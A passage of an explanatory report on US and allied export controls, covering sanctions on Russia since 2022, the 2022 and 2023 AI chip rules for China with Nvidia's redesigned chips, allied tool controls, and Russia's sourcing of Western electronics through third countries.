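BIS added Belarus in a separate rule on 2 March, because Russia had used Belarusian territory for the invasion. It then extended the controls to goods that had little to do with advanced technology. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Russia Oil Industry Sanctions* (2022) describes new restrictions on oil refining equipment and 91 additions to the Entity List, including companies in Estonia, Kazakhstan and Singapore. On 11 March, BIS restricted luxury goods, including expensive cars, spirits and jewellery. In April, according to the official summary reproduced by Descartes, it extended the licence requirement to the whole Commerce Control List. In September, it restricted more goods useful for advanced manufacturing and chemical or biological weapons, and applied the military version to more entities (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2022).

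These additions also changed how the rules identified goods. For ordinary industrial products, most of which are not on the Commerce Control List, BIS used tariff codes, the numbers that importers and exporters already put on customs forms. In May 2023 it completed its coverage of tariff chapters 84, 85 and 90, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls, Other Sanctions on Russia Expanded*. Those chapters include most machinery, electrical equipment and precision instruments. The approach is crude, since one code can cover both a missile part and a washing machine part, but customs officers and banks can use it without knowing a product's technical specifications.

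In June 2024, BIS gathered the Russia provisions into one section and began requiring licences for certain unlisted software. By the end of that year, Commerce had listed more than 900 foreign entities for supporting Russia's military. Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) shows the main restrictions still in force in December 2025.

### How an exemption built a coalition

The rule would have given BIS authority over a great deal of European and Japanese trade with Russia, but a country that committed to "substantially similar" controls under its own law could go on an exclusion list. Both foreign direct product rules would then stop applying to goods shipped from that country. The first 32 countries on the list were the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BIS accepted some countries before their controls had taken effect.

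The exemption also changed the *de minimis* calculation. Suppose a company sells Russia a $100,000 control unit containing $30,000 of American parts that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. If the company ships the unit from India, the parts count as controlled American content. Their 30 percent share exceeds the 25 percent ceiling, so the EAR covers the whole unit. If the company ships it from Germany, the parts don't count under BIS's guidance, so the controlled American share is zero and German controls govern the sale.

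This gave governments a practical reason to join, because their exporters could deal with licensing officials at home, under familiar laws, and avoid the risk of violating American law. It also addressed the complaint that European companies had made in 2021.

South Korea's decision shows how this may have worked. The country had not imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014. According to the Japan Institute of International Affairs (2022), President Moon Jae-in announced on 24 February that South Korea would support the new sanctions. Four days later his government decided to restrict internationally controlled goods and began considering the wider American list, including semiconductors. BIS exempted South Korea in the second week of March. The use of American technology throughout South Korea's chip and electronics factories may explain the speed, but governments were also reacting to the invasion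 itself. Kendler attributed the coalition to "a shared horror", and the two motives are hard to separate.

Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland joined in April, bringing the number of exempted countries to 37. Taiwan published a list of 57 controlled items the same month, as Euronews (2022) reported, but BIS did not exempt it until February 2023. The exclusion list in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024) has 38 names, including Taiwan. BIS came to call these countries and the United States the Global Export Control Coalition.

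The coalition worked outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and so avoided Russia's veto. Unlike CoCom's members, the partners did not vote on each other's exports, and the United States alone decided which countries qualified for its exemption. The partners shared the main product controls, but some kept their own lists of restricted Russian companies while others relied on financial sanctions. China, India and Turkey did not join, so the coalition's laws did not govern much of Russia's remaining trade.

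The controls cost Europe more in lost exports than they cost the United States. *Russia Shifting Import Sources Amid U.S. and Allied Export Restrictions* (David, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), a study for the think tank Silverado, compares trade in October 2021 and October 2022. EU exports to Russia fell by 52 percent, or $4.6 billion, while American exports fell by 85 percent, or $0.4 billion.

### What officials wanted, and the first-year evidence

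Officials differed on how soon the intended effects would appear. Biden promised severe costs "immediately and over time". On the day of the invasion, BIS said in *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022) that it aimed to cut off vital technology, cause key industries to "atrophy", and signal solidarity with Ukraine. Five weeks later Kendler said that BIS had never expected export controls, unlike financial sanctions, to have immediate effects.

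U.S. officials also did not say how large an effect would count as success. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) drew on interviews with officials and nearly 300 press releases and found no measurable targets. Commerce, for example, estimated how much more Russia was paying for components but had not set a desired increase. The available evidence can therefore show whether Russia suffered, but not whether the controls met their goals.

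Russia's imports fell sharply at first. Russia had stopped publishing detailed import data, so David and colleagues collected trade records from 98 economies. In April 2022, Russia's imports were 43 percent below their monthly median for January 2019 to February 2022, but by September they were back above it. Total imports include food, clothes and cars, and many Western companies left Russia voluntarily, so the figures reflect the combined effect of the war, sanctions and corporate decisions.

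GAO also tried to estimate how Russia's economy would have performed without the events of 2022. It compared Russia with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen so that their combined economic record before 2022 resembled Russia's. The mix consisted of Poland, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan. Russia's growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than that of the synthetic control, but there was no statistically significant gap in 2023 or 2024. The method cannot separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the war, and rising military spending supported Russian output after 2022.

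GAO added up the exports to Russia that 51 countries and Hong Kong reported under 50 product codes, which cover the goods most useful for weapons. Before the invasion, these exporters accounted for 95 percent of reported trade in the goods. In 2024 prices, the total fell 40 percent, from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023.

The actual decline was probably smaller than GAO found, because GAO relied on exporters' reports, which can miss mislabelled goods and shipments through third countries. State Department analysts found, for instance, that Russian records showed rising imports of priority goods from Turkey while Turkey reported falling exports. Kyiv School of Economics' *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) put Russia's imports of priority goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent below the level before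 sanctions.

However, the dollar totals also reflect higher prices. Commerce estimated that Russia paid about 135 percent more on average for microelectronics after the invasion. If the estimate is right and the mix of products stayed the same, the money that bought 100 chips before the invasion would buy about 43 after it. Commerce was judging its own policy, and Russia may have been buying a different mix of chips, but the estimate suggests that spending could recover well before quantities did.

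Stockpiles reduced the initial effect of the controls. Russian chip imports grew sharply in late 2021, although David and colleagues had no figures for how many chips Russian companies held in reserve. After the invasion, China and Hong Kong supplied part of what Russia could no longer buy directly, but total chip imports were still lower in late 2022 than before the war.

Kendler's speech gave early examples of damage to factories, including a Ukrainian government report that two major tank plants had stopped work for lack of foreign components. She also said that TSMC's withdrawal had cut off a Russian designer of processors for military and intelligence systems, and that the carmaker Lada had closed its production lines. The loss of TSMC was the clearest of these effects, because Russia had no comparable foundry. The tank report came from a government at war with Russia, and the evidence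 on cars suggests that such stoppages could be temporary. David and colleagues found that Russian carmakers were gradually restoring advanced features to their vehicles by the end of the year, although imported parts were still scarce.

The effect on weapons was slower and harder to measure. *Out of Stock* (Bergmann et al., 2023) found that Russian makers of tanks, missiles, drones and aircraft were short of foreign components and used lower-quality substitutes. State Department officials told GAO that Russia had come to rely on decades-old equipment and on inferior munitions from Iran and North Korea. Heavy losses in Ukraine would have caused some of this even without export controls. Russia could also use common chips for many military purposes, and those were the easiest to find elsewhere. Press reports suggested that it was taking chips out of household appliances and old computers, but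 David and colleagues considered it unclear how widespread this was.

The controls worked better as a signal to allies than to Russia's other suppliers. Dozens of governments restricted their own trade with Russia within weeks. Commerce's figures show that exports of controlled types of goods to Russia from China, Hong Kong and India also fell immediately after the invasion, perhaps because companies feared American penalties and because trade was generally disrupted. By early 2023 those exports had returned to their previous level.

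### What officials took from Russia to China

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the export controls on Russia as a success that could inform American technology policy more widely. In his *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as stop dangerous sales.

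Sullivan applied this to advanced technology generally. He rejected the old "sliding scale" of staying only a couple of generations ahead, which was much like the unwritten practice GAO had reported in 2002. He called for as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

His account of Russia was optimistic. The dishwasher story was an anecdote about substitution, and total Russian imports were returning to their pre-war level that same month. But weak results against Russia did not necessarily mean the controls would be weak against China. Russia mostly needed common components that many countries made or could resell, whereas the most advanced AI chips came from very few factories. The foreign direct product rule was better suited to restricting those chips.

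Cooperation with allies was harder to repeat with China, because no recent invasion had united governments against it and allied companies had far more business there to lose. Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, recommended to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2022), which advises Congress, that the Russia coalition become a permanent export control regime with aims beyond preventing weapons proliferation. She also recommended a task force to study supply chain chokepoints. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, contrasts the Russia coalition with the chip controls that BIS imposed on China three weeks after Sullivan's speech, without a commitment from allies to join.

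## The AI chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The chip rules that BIS issued against China on 7 October 2022 put Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible" into practice. Earlier, when the United States aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead, the limit on what China could buy rose as the technology improved. Under the new aim, officials could leave a limit unchanged while the best American products moved further past it.

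Sullivan wanted this only for some technologies. He expected about 80 percent of the country's success to depend on 20 percent of its technologies, and he singled out computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He included microelectronics and AI in computing, and said progress there was also driving military modernisation. Export controls were only part of his plan. President Biden had just signed the CHIPS Act, which set aside $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research.

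BIS gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rule. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. BIS said China was also using this computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its own citizens. Its most specific example dated from 2015, when BIS found that China's National University of Defense Technology had built two supercomputers with American processors. BIS believed that China used them in nuclear weapons work.

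BIS justified applying the licence requirement to every buyer in China, including an online shop, by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research, commercial firms and the arms industry. BIS argued that, because of this policy, an exporter often cannot tell which sales will end up helping the military. It therefore based the requirement on the chip's performance and destination, regardless of the buyer.

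A member of the public later objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced much of the chip rule a year later, BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons. But it said that the most advanced ones, such as hypersonic missiles, and the supercomputers used to design weapons do need advanced chips. Its case therefore depended heavily on what China could design and plan with large amounts of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), and less on the chips inside a missile.

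### What the October 2022 rule controlled

The 2022 rule's controls on chipmaking tools took effect on 7 October, its limits on what Americans could do for Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and its controls on chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

A chip needed a licence for China if it passed two tests. The first measured processing performance:

bits × TOPS = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

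The threshold was 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's tera operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers it works with. Most AI chips can do more operations per second with shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length lets officials compare chips that work at different precisions. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

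The other test measured how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, not counting its working memory. The threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions. This speed matters for training because developers split a large model across many processors, which have to share partial results constantly. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle part of the time.

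BIS told exporters to use the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, as if every part of the chip were working at once. Exporters had to ignore the higher processing speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data. A chip also met the speed test if someone could program it to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a manufacturer could not escape the rule with a software limit that the customer could remove.

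The licence requirement also applied to computers containing such chips, to chips made abroad (through the foreign direct product rule) and to some chip designs sent out of China. A Chinese company that used American design software needed a licence to send the design of a controlled chip to a foreign foundry. BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. It expected the whole rule to produce about 1,700 extra applications a year, 1,600 of them from the chip controls.

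BIS also extended its controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to many more foreign-made goods. These organisations included national supercomputing centres, the chip designers Phytium and Higon, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

**Supercomputers.** A separate control covered less powerful goods if the seller knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. By Nvidia's specifications, about 10,300 of its A100 processors or 3,000 of its H100s would reach either threshold.

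The space limit corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor, including the gaps between racks. An operator could in principle avoid the definition by spreading the same machines over a larger area, though this would require longer connections. For systems that met the definition, the control applied to repairs and replacement parts as well as new equipment, and exporters could not use any of the usual licence exceptions.

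BIS wanted to stop China from making the chips it could no longer buy. The rule listed eleven kinds of deposition machine, mostly for making the tiny metal contacts and wires that connect transistors. One kind could fill openings less than 40 nanometres wide, and more than five times as deep as they were wide, with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps.

A broader control depended on the factory. An exporter needed a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knew that the item would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that made any of the following:

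| Type of chip | What the factory makes | Limit in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processors | 16/14-nanometre node or smaller, or any non-planar design |
| NAND | Flash storage | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM | Working memory | 18-nanometre half-pitch or less |

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and the number in its name no longer matches any particular dimension on the chip. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon, which gives better control of the current. The industry adopted them at about the 16/14-nanometre generation. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on a memory chip.

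Exporters who did not know what a factory made still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications, except those for factories in China whose owners were based in the United States or certain friendly countries, which it reviewed case by case. That exception mattered most to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all had large factories in China.

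**US persons.** The item controls still did not cover machines and parts with no American content or technology. To restrict some of these, BIS required American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they were, to get a licence before shipping them to an advanced Chinese chip factory, servicing them there, or helping someone else do either. BIS relied on its power over Americans' support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It argued that advanced chips could contribute to those programmes, so working for such a factory could amount to support.

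This extended a power meant for weapons programmes to an engineer repairing a commercial machine, and it drew many of the objections. Companies said that foreign employers did not keep records of which staff were American, that firms would avoid hiring Americans, and that non-Americans could easily replace them. Another commenter predicted that some engineers would give up their citizenship. BIS replied that it strongly discouraged doing so but had no authority over immigration.

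ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China within days of the October 2022 rules. BIS later published guidance and wrote it into the 2023 rules. The guidance exempted clerical work and published research, and limited the control on logistics companies to delivering the goods or authorising delivery. BIS also exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or friendly countries from much of the control on advanced factories, which then applied mainly to Americans working for Chinese companies.

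### Nvidia's A800 and H800

Nvidia had the most to lose from the chip threshold. The US government had already told it by letter in August 2022 that it needed licences to sell the A100 and the newer H100 to China. The October rule turned that private instruction into a public standard, so Nvidia knew what it could still sell.

The A100 exceeded both thresholds by small margins. Its processing performance was 4,992, and its links to other Nvidia chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either figure. In November 2022 it announced the A800, the same processor with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. The connection to the host computer also counted towards the limit, but it added only about 64 gigabytes a second, so the total stayed well under 600.

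Nvidia did the same with the H100 a few months later. The H800 kept the H100's performance of nearly 16,000 in AI calculations, more than three times the threshold, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but which matters little for AI.

Selling chips with slower links was legal because BIS controlled only chips that met both its performance test and its link-speed test. The slower links made little difference to a company running a finished model on a few chips. Training a large model across thousands of chips took longer, but engineers could recover some of the lost time by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data. By October 2023, BIS had concluded, without naming the products, that some chips below its thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training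 capability" to the ones it had controlled.

### The October 2023 thresholds

BIS announced two new rules on 17 October 2023, one on chips and one on chipmaking tools. They took effect on 17 November, according to Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). On 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply the licence requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips immediately, so customers lost most of the month they might have used to stockpile them.

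The chip rule dropped the link-speed test, although BIS's reply to one commenter said it had kept it. What remained was a clearer version of the performance measure, called total processing performance (TPP). BIS changed it partly because companies had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation", so two engineers could get different results for the same chip. The new formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

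added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles the figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

BIS's other new measure was performance density:

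performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by attaching a large, cheap piece of older silicon.

Nvidia advertises 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the A100, which is 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The die measures 826 square millimetres, so the density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

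BIS used the two measures to create two tiers. A chip that met any row of the following table was a controlled chip.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Without the density test, a customer could have bought several small chips in place of one large one. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into four equal pieces, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800, but its density would still have been 19.4, so it would have needed a licence. Nvidia would have had to cut the chip into ten pieces to get the TPP of each below 1,600. The customer would then have needed ten times as many packages, and far more connections between them, to get the same computing power.

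The next table applies both rules to six Nvidia chips. The figures are Nvidia's published specifications, except those for the H20, which come from press and analyst reports. "Yes" means that the chip met the thresholds and needed a licence for export to China.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 thresholds | October 2023 thresholds |
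|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The A800 and H800 became controlled because BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion. The H200, which Nvidia announced in November 2023, scores the same as the H100 on both formulas because it uses the same processor. It has more and faster memory, but neither formula includes memory.

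Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold. The rule left very little room for a more powerful chip. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 could avoid the controls only if its density was below 1.6, which requires a die of more than 1,500 square millimetres. Lithography machines can print only about 860 square millimetres in one exposure. A single-die chip for data centres therefore had to stay under 2,400, and a chip close to that limit needed a very large die to keep its density below 3.2. As a result, the H20 has a die the size of the H100's but only about 15 percent of its computing power.

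But Nvidia could keep everything the formulas left out. The H20 had the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second, and its memory could deliver about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. When a trained model generates text, the processor often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating, so the H20 could sometimes do this faster than the H100, though it was far worse for training.

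Whether a chip needed a licence also depended on what the manufacturer had designed and marketed it for. BIS excluded chips not meant for data centres if their TPP was under 4,800, to avoid covering ordinary consumer products. Gaming chips above that line, and data-centre chips in the lower tier, could go to China under a new exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to review the sale with other departments and could deny the exception.

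### More countries, and buyers with Chinese parents

The 2023 rule also responded to buyers who went around the controls. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres outside China. The 2022 chip control had applied only to exports to China. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) records that BIS extended it to Macau in January 2023 because of the risk that goods would pass through there to China.

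BIS now required a licence for chips going to any country in its Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, except close partners in groups A:5 and A:6. The new countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS presumed approval of applications for most of them, so the requirement let it monitor sales more than block them. But it presumed denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Sales of the most advanced chips to companies with such parents also needed a licence in countries where other sales did not.

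Chinese customers could still rent computing power from a foreign company's data centre. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules, including checks on their customers, but did not impose any such rules. It also added five warning signs that should prompt a company to examine a transaction more closely, including one to help foundries judge whether the controls covered a chip design.

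The rules were complicated even for specialists. BIS received 43 responses to the 2022 rule, and one commenter thought that only a small group of experts could understand it. BIS disagreed, but said it had simplified the chip entry. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024) reports that BIS released corrections and clarifications to both 2023 rules on 29 March 2024.

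### The Dutch and Japanese tool controls

In October 2022 the Netherlands and Japan had not yet agreed to match the American tool controls, so ASML could still sell immersion lithography machines to China, and Tokyo Electron could still sell many of the kinds of tools that American firms now needed licences to export. If this had continued, American companies would have lost sales as Chinese factories switched suppliers.

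American officials negotiated with both governments over the next months, and press reports described an agreement at the end of January 2023. None of the three governments published a text. Each ally then issued rules under its own law, and neither named China in them.

Japan announced in March 2023 that it would control 23 types of chipmaking equipment, covering cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The rule took effect on 23 July. Exports to China needed individual approval, while those to 42 friendly countries and territories went through a simpler process. The Dutch government published its list in June, and it took effect on 1 September. It covered the more advanced immersion lithography machines, starting with ASML's NXT:2000i, and some deposition tools. China already could not buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

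BIS revised its own list in October 2023. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* (2023), the agency removed the separate entry it had created a year earlier, moved those machines to 3B001, the main entry for chipmaking equipment, and added more types. Because 3B001 contains the internationally agreed controls on such equipment, the American list became easier to compare with the allied lists.

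The main remaining difference between the Dutch and American rules concerned older immersion machines. Immersion machines cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so chipmakers build up a layer in several passes. The alignment error between passes is called overlay. The Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. The American rule of October 2023 also covered machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory, which brought in ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i. Chipmakers can use such machines to make 7-nanometre chips, though more slowly and with more defects.

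BIS claimed authority over these machines until September 2024, when the Dutch government began controlling them itself and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for their export licenses. The three governments took nearly two years to cover the same lithography machines.

Chinese chipmakers used the time before the new controls took full effect to buy lithography machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Some of these sales were earlier orders that ASML had not been able to fill sooner, and many of the machines were for older types of chips. Even so, a factory keeps a lithography machine for many years and can go on using it even if export rules tighten later. ASML could also ship some of the newly controlled machines under licence until the end of 2023, although the Dutch government revoked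 part of one licence shortly before the deadline.

The allies' rules left other gaps. The Dutch and Japanese governments controlled only listed machines, whereas the American rule also covered unlisted goods going to an advanced factory. Neither government copied the American ban on citizens supporting such factories. A Dutch or Japanese engineer could maintain a machine in an advanced Chinese factory, while an American doing the same job for a Chinese employer would need a licence. Chipmaking tools need constant repair and spare parts, so this weakened the controls on machines that China had already bought.

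### Whether hardware thresholds can last

Critics inside and outside the chip industry argued that manufacturers can see from a hardware threshold exactly how to get around it, and that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated because chips improve so quickly. Nvidia's products were good evidence for their case. The company announced the A800 a month after the 2022 rule, and the press reported the H20's specifications within a month of the 2023 rule.

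As chips get faster, ordinary products also cross the thresholds that BIS set for specialised ones. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, had a TPP of about 5,300, so exporting it to China required a licence or a notification. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version with a TPP of about 4,700. BIS had anticipated some of this by excluding consumer chips, but it capped that exclusion at a TPP of 4,800 too, so each new generation of gaming cards would bring more products over the limit.

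BIS answered that it would keep reviewing the controls, including numerical limits "that over time may need to be reevaluated". When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the 2023 rules, she said that updates would probably come at least once a year. In December she warned chip companies that if they redesigned a product to get around the threshold and it still let China do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day.

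There are still good reasons to use thresholds. A customs officer or a small distributor can check a TPP figure against a data sheet, but neither can easily find out what a Chinese customer will do with a chip. Controlling only military uses would bring back the difficulty that led BIS to apply the controls to all of China.

Redesigned chips did not cancel the effect of the rules. Nvidia's first redesign for China had a third less link speed than the A100 but the same computing power, because BIS had chosen a poor measure. After BIS corrected the measure, the best comparable product had about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal. The H20's fast memory shows that the corrected rules still left out memory speed, but the redesigns do not show that every measure will fail in the same way.

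The delay is harder to defend. Customers could legally buy the A800 for nearly a year, and those chips remained in Chinese data centres afterwards. BIS had said that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers "substantial time" to acquire key tools and stockpile parts. The same reasoning applies to a threshold that takes a year to correct. Raimondo's promise to act the next day was unrealistic for a rule that several departments had to agree on, and BIS did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

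## How Russia kept getting electronics, 2022 to 2026

Western electronics still turn up in Russian missiles and drones, more than four years after the United States and its partners stopped licensing most sales of them to Russia. Much of the reason is that the parts are so widely used. A missile needs processors, memory, power regulators and chips that turn sensor signals into numbers, and manufacturers make most of these by the million for cars, factory machines and kitchen appliances. They sell them through distributors, who sell on to smaller distributors and brokers. A chip may change owners several times before it reaches a Russian factory, and its maker often knows only the first buyer. Many of the chips in a missile cost a few dollars each, compared with the tens of thousands an AI accelerator can cost.

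Some of the parts are also decades old. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* includes a photograph of a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988 on a circuit board from a Russian 9M727 missile.

### Parts recovered from weapons

The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline* in August 2022. Its researchers spent months in Ukraine examining 27 modern Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, radios and jamming equipment, that Ukrainian forces had captured, shot down or found abandoned. They found at least 450 different foreign-made components, of which 317 appeared to come from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Analog Devices and Texas Instruments made nearly a quarter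 of the Western parts, according to a Reuters story in HeraldLIVE (2022). Nothing suggested that the manufacturers had knowingly supplied Russia.

RUSI counted types of parts, so its figure does not show how many chips Russia needs. It is also weak evidence of whether the 2022 controls worked, because Russia had probably built most of these weapons before the invasion. Many of the parts also go into household goods such as microwaves and were not under export control, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022). The study did establish that Russian arms makers relied heavily on foreign suppliers. RUSI concluded that the right policies could make the damage to Russia's military permanent.

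Ukrainian officials have since given much larger numbers. In October 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 missiles and drones Russia had launched in one night contained 102,785 foreign-made parts, about 100,700 of them in the drones. The drone figure works out to exactly 203 parts for each of the 496 drones, so officials had evidently multiplied a standard parts list by the number launched. The total's accuracy therefore depends on how representative the drones they had taken apart were. A raw count also gives the simplest part the same weight as a processor.

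Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes War & Sanctions, a catalogue of recovered components. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) cites it as evidence that controlled Western parts are still getting through. Many manufacturers stamp a date code on their chips, and a code later than February 2022 shows that the part reached Russia despite the controls. A part with an older code may have come from a stockpile.

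### The Common High Priority List

The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed on a list of the goods that Russian arms makers want most. BIS published 38 customs codes in July 2023 and later added seven, including one for the bearings that heavy vehicles need. Five more followed in February 2024, bringing the total to 50, according to the law firm BakerHostetler (2024).

BIS publishes the list to warn companies that other buyers may divert these goods to Russia. The list itself bans nothing new, because selling the goods to Russia already required a licence. The UK government's *Russia Sanctions* cautions that the list does not cover all of the UK's trade restrictions. A bank or freight company can check every invoice against the list's fifty six-digit codes, but could hardly do so with the whole body of controls.

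BIS sorts the codes into four tiers and splits each of the third and fourth into two parts. The table lists the tiers and what the KSE Institute, the Kyiv School of Economics' research centre, found about each.

| Tier | Goods | Russia's supply since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong replaced the Netherlands as the largest supplier, on a smaller scale |
| 2 | Wireless, satellite navigation and passive electronic parts | Non-Chinese suppliers charge less than the world price |
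| 3.A | Discrete electronic parts, navigation equipment, digital cameras | Mostly China, with a brief surge from India in 2024 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components | New suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and probably little overall decline |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia still pays well above the world price |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | The only tier in which imports grew, at high Chinese prices |

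Tier 1 matters most because Russia makes few of these chips and only a limited number of companies elsewhere do.

### The trade through third countries

By Risinger and Hilgenstock's count, China supplied 25 to 30 percent of Russia's priority goods before the war and now supplies around 75 to 85 percent. In simpler goods, Chinese manufacturers replaced Western ones. In 2021, for example, Russia bought static converters, which change electric power from one form to another, about equally from China and from the countries that later imposed controls. By 2025, China accounted for 95 percent of reported exports of static converters to Russia.

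Chinese suppliers did not do the same for processors and other advanced circuits. Russia turned to Hong Kong for these. Hong Kong is one of the world's largest centres for reselling chips made elsewhere, and Risinger and Hilgenstock think many of the chips may still be Western. The trade is smaller than the one it replaced. In 2021 Russia bought about $20 million of Tier 1 goods a month from the Netherlands, and in December that year it bought $63 million, apparently to build a stockpile. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), an earlier edition of the same series, found that Hong Kong's monthly sales barely made up for the loss of the Dutch ones alone.

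Other routes opened and closed quickly. Malaysia's sales of Tier 3.B goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's reported sales of priority goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which it has published figures. Kazakhstan's figures stop a year earlier. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level trade data, but KSE estimated that about 5 percent of Russia's priority imports came from there in 2023.

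Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods that clear customs there face few further checks on the way to Russia. Even so, Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that Western companies had rerouted their former Russian trade through the union on a large scale. In Tier 2, almost all of the increase was in one product code, for network equipment, and came mainly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia.

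Researchers cannot make the same check for Turkey, Hong Kong or the Emirates, which buy so many Western electronics for their own use and for ordinary resale that a diverted shipment does not stand out in the totals. China buys even more. Trade statistics can show that Russia is buying more from a country, but they rarely show which of those goods originally came from the West.

### What Russia pays

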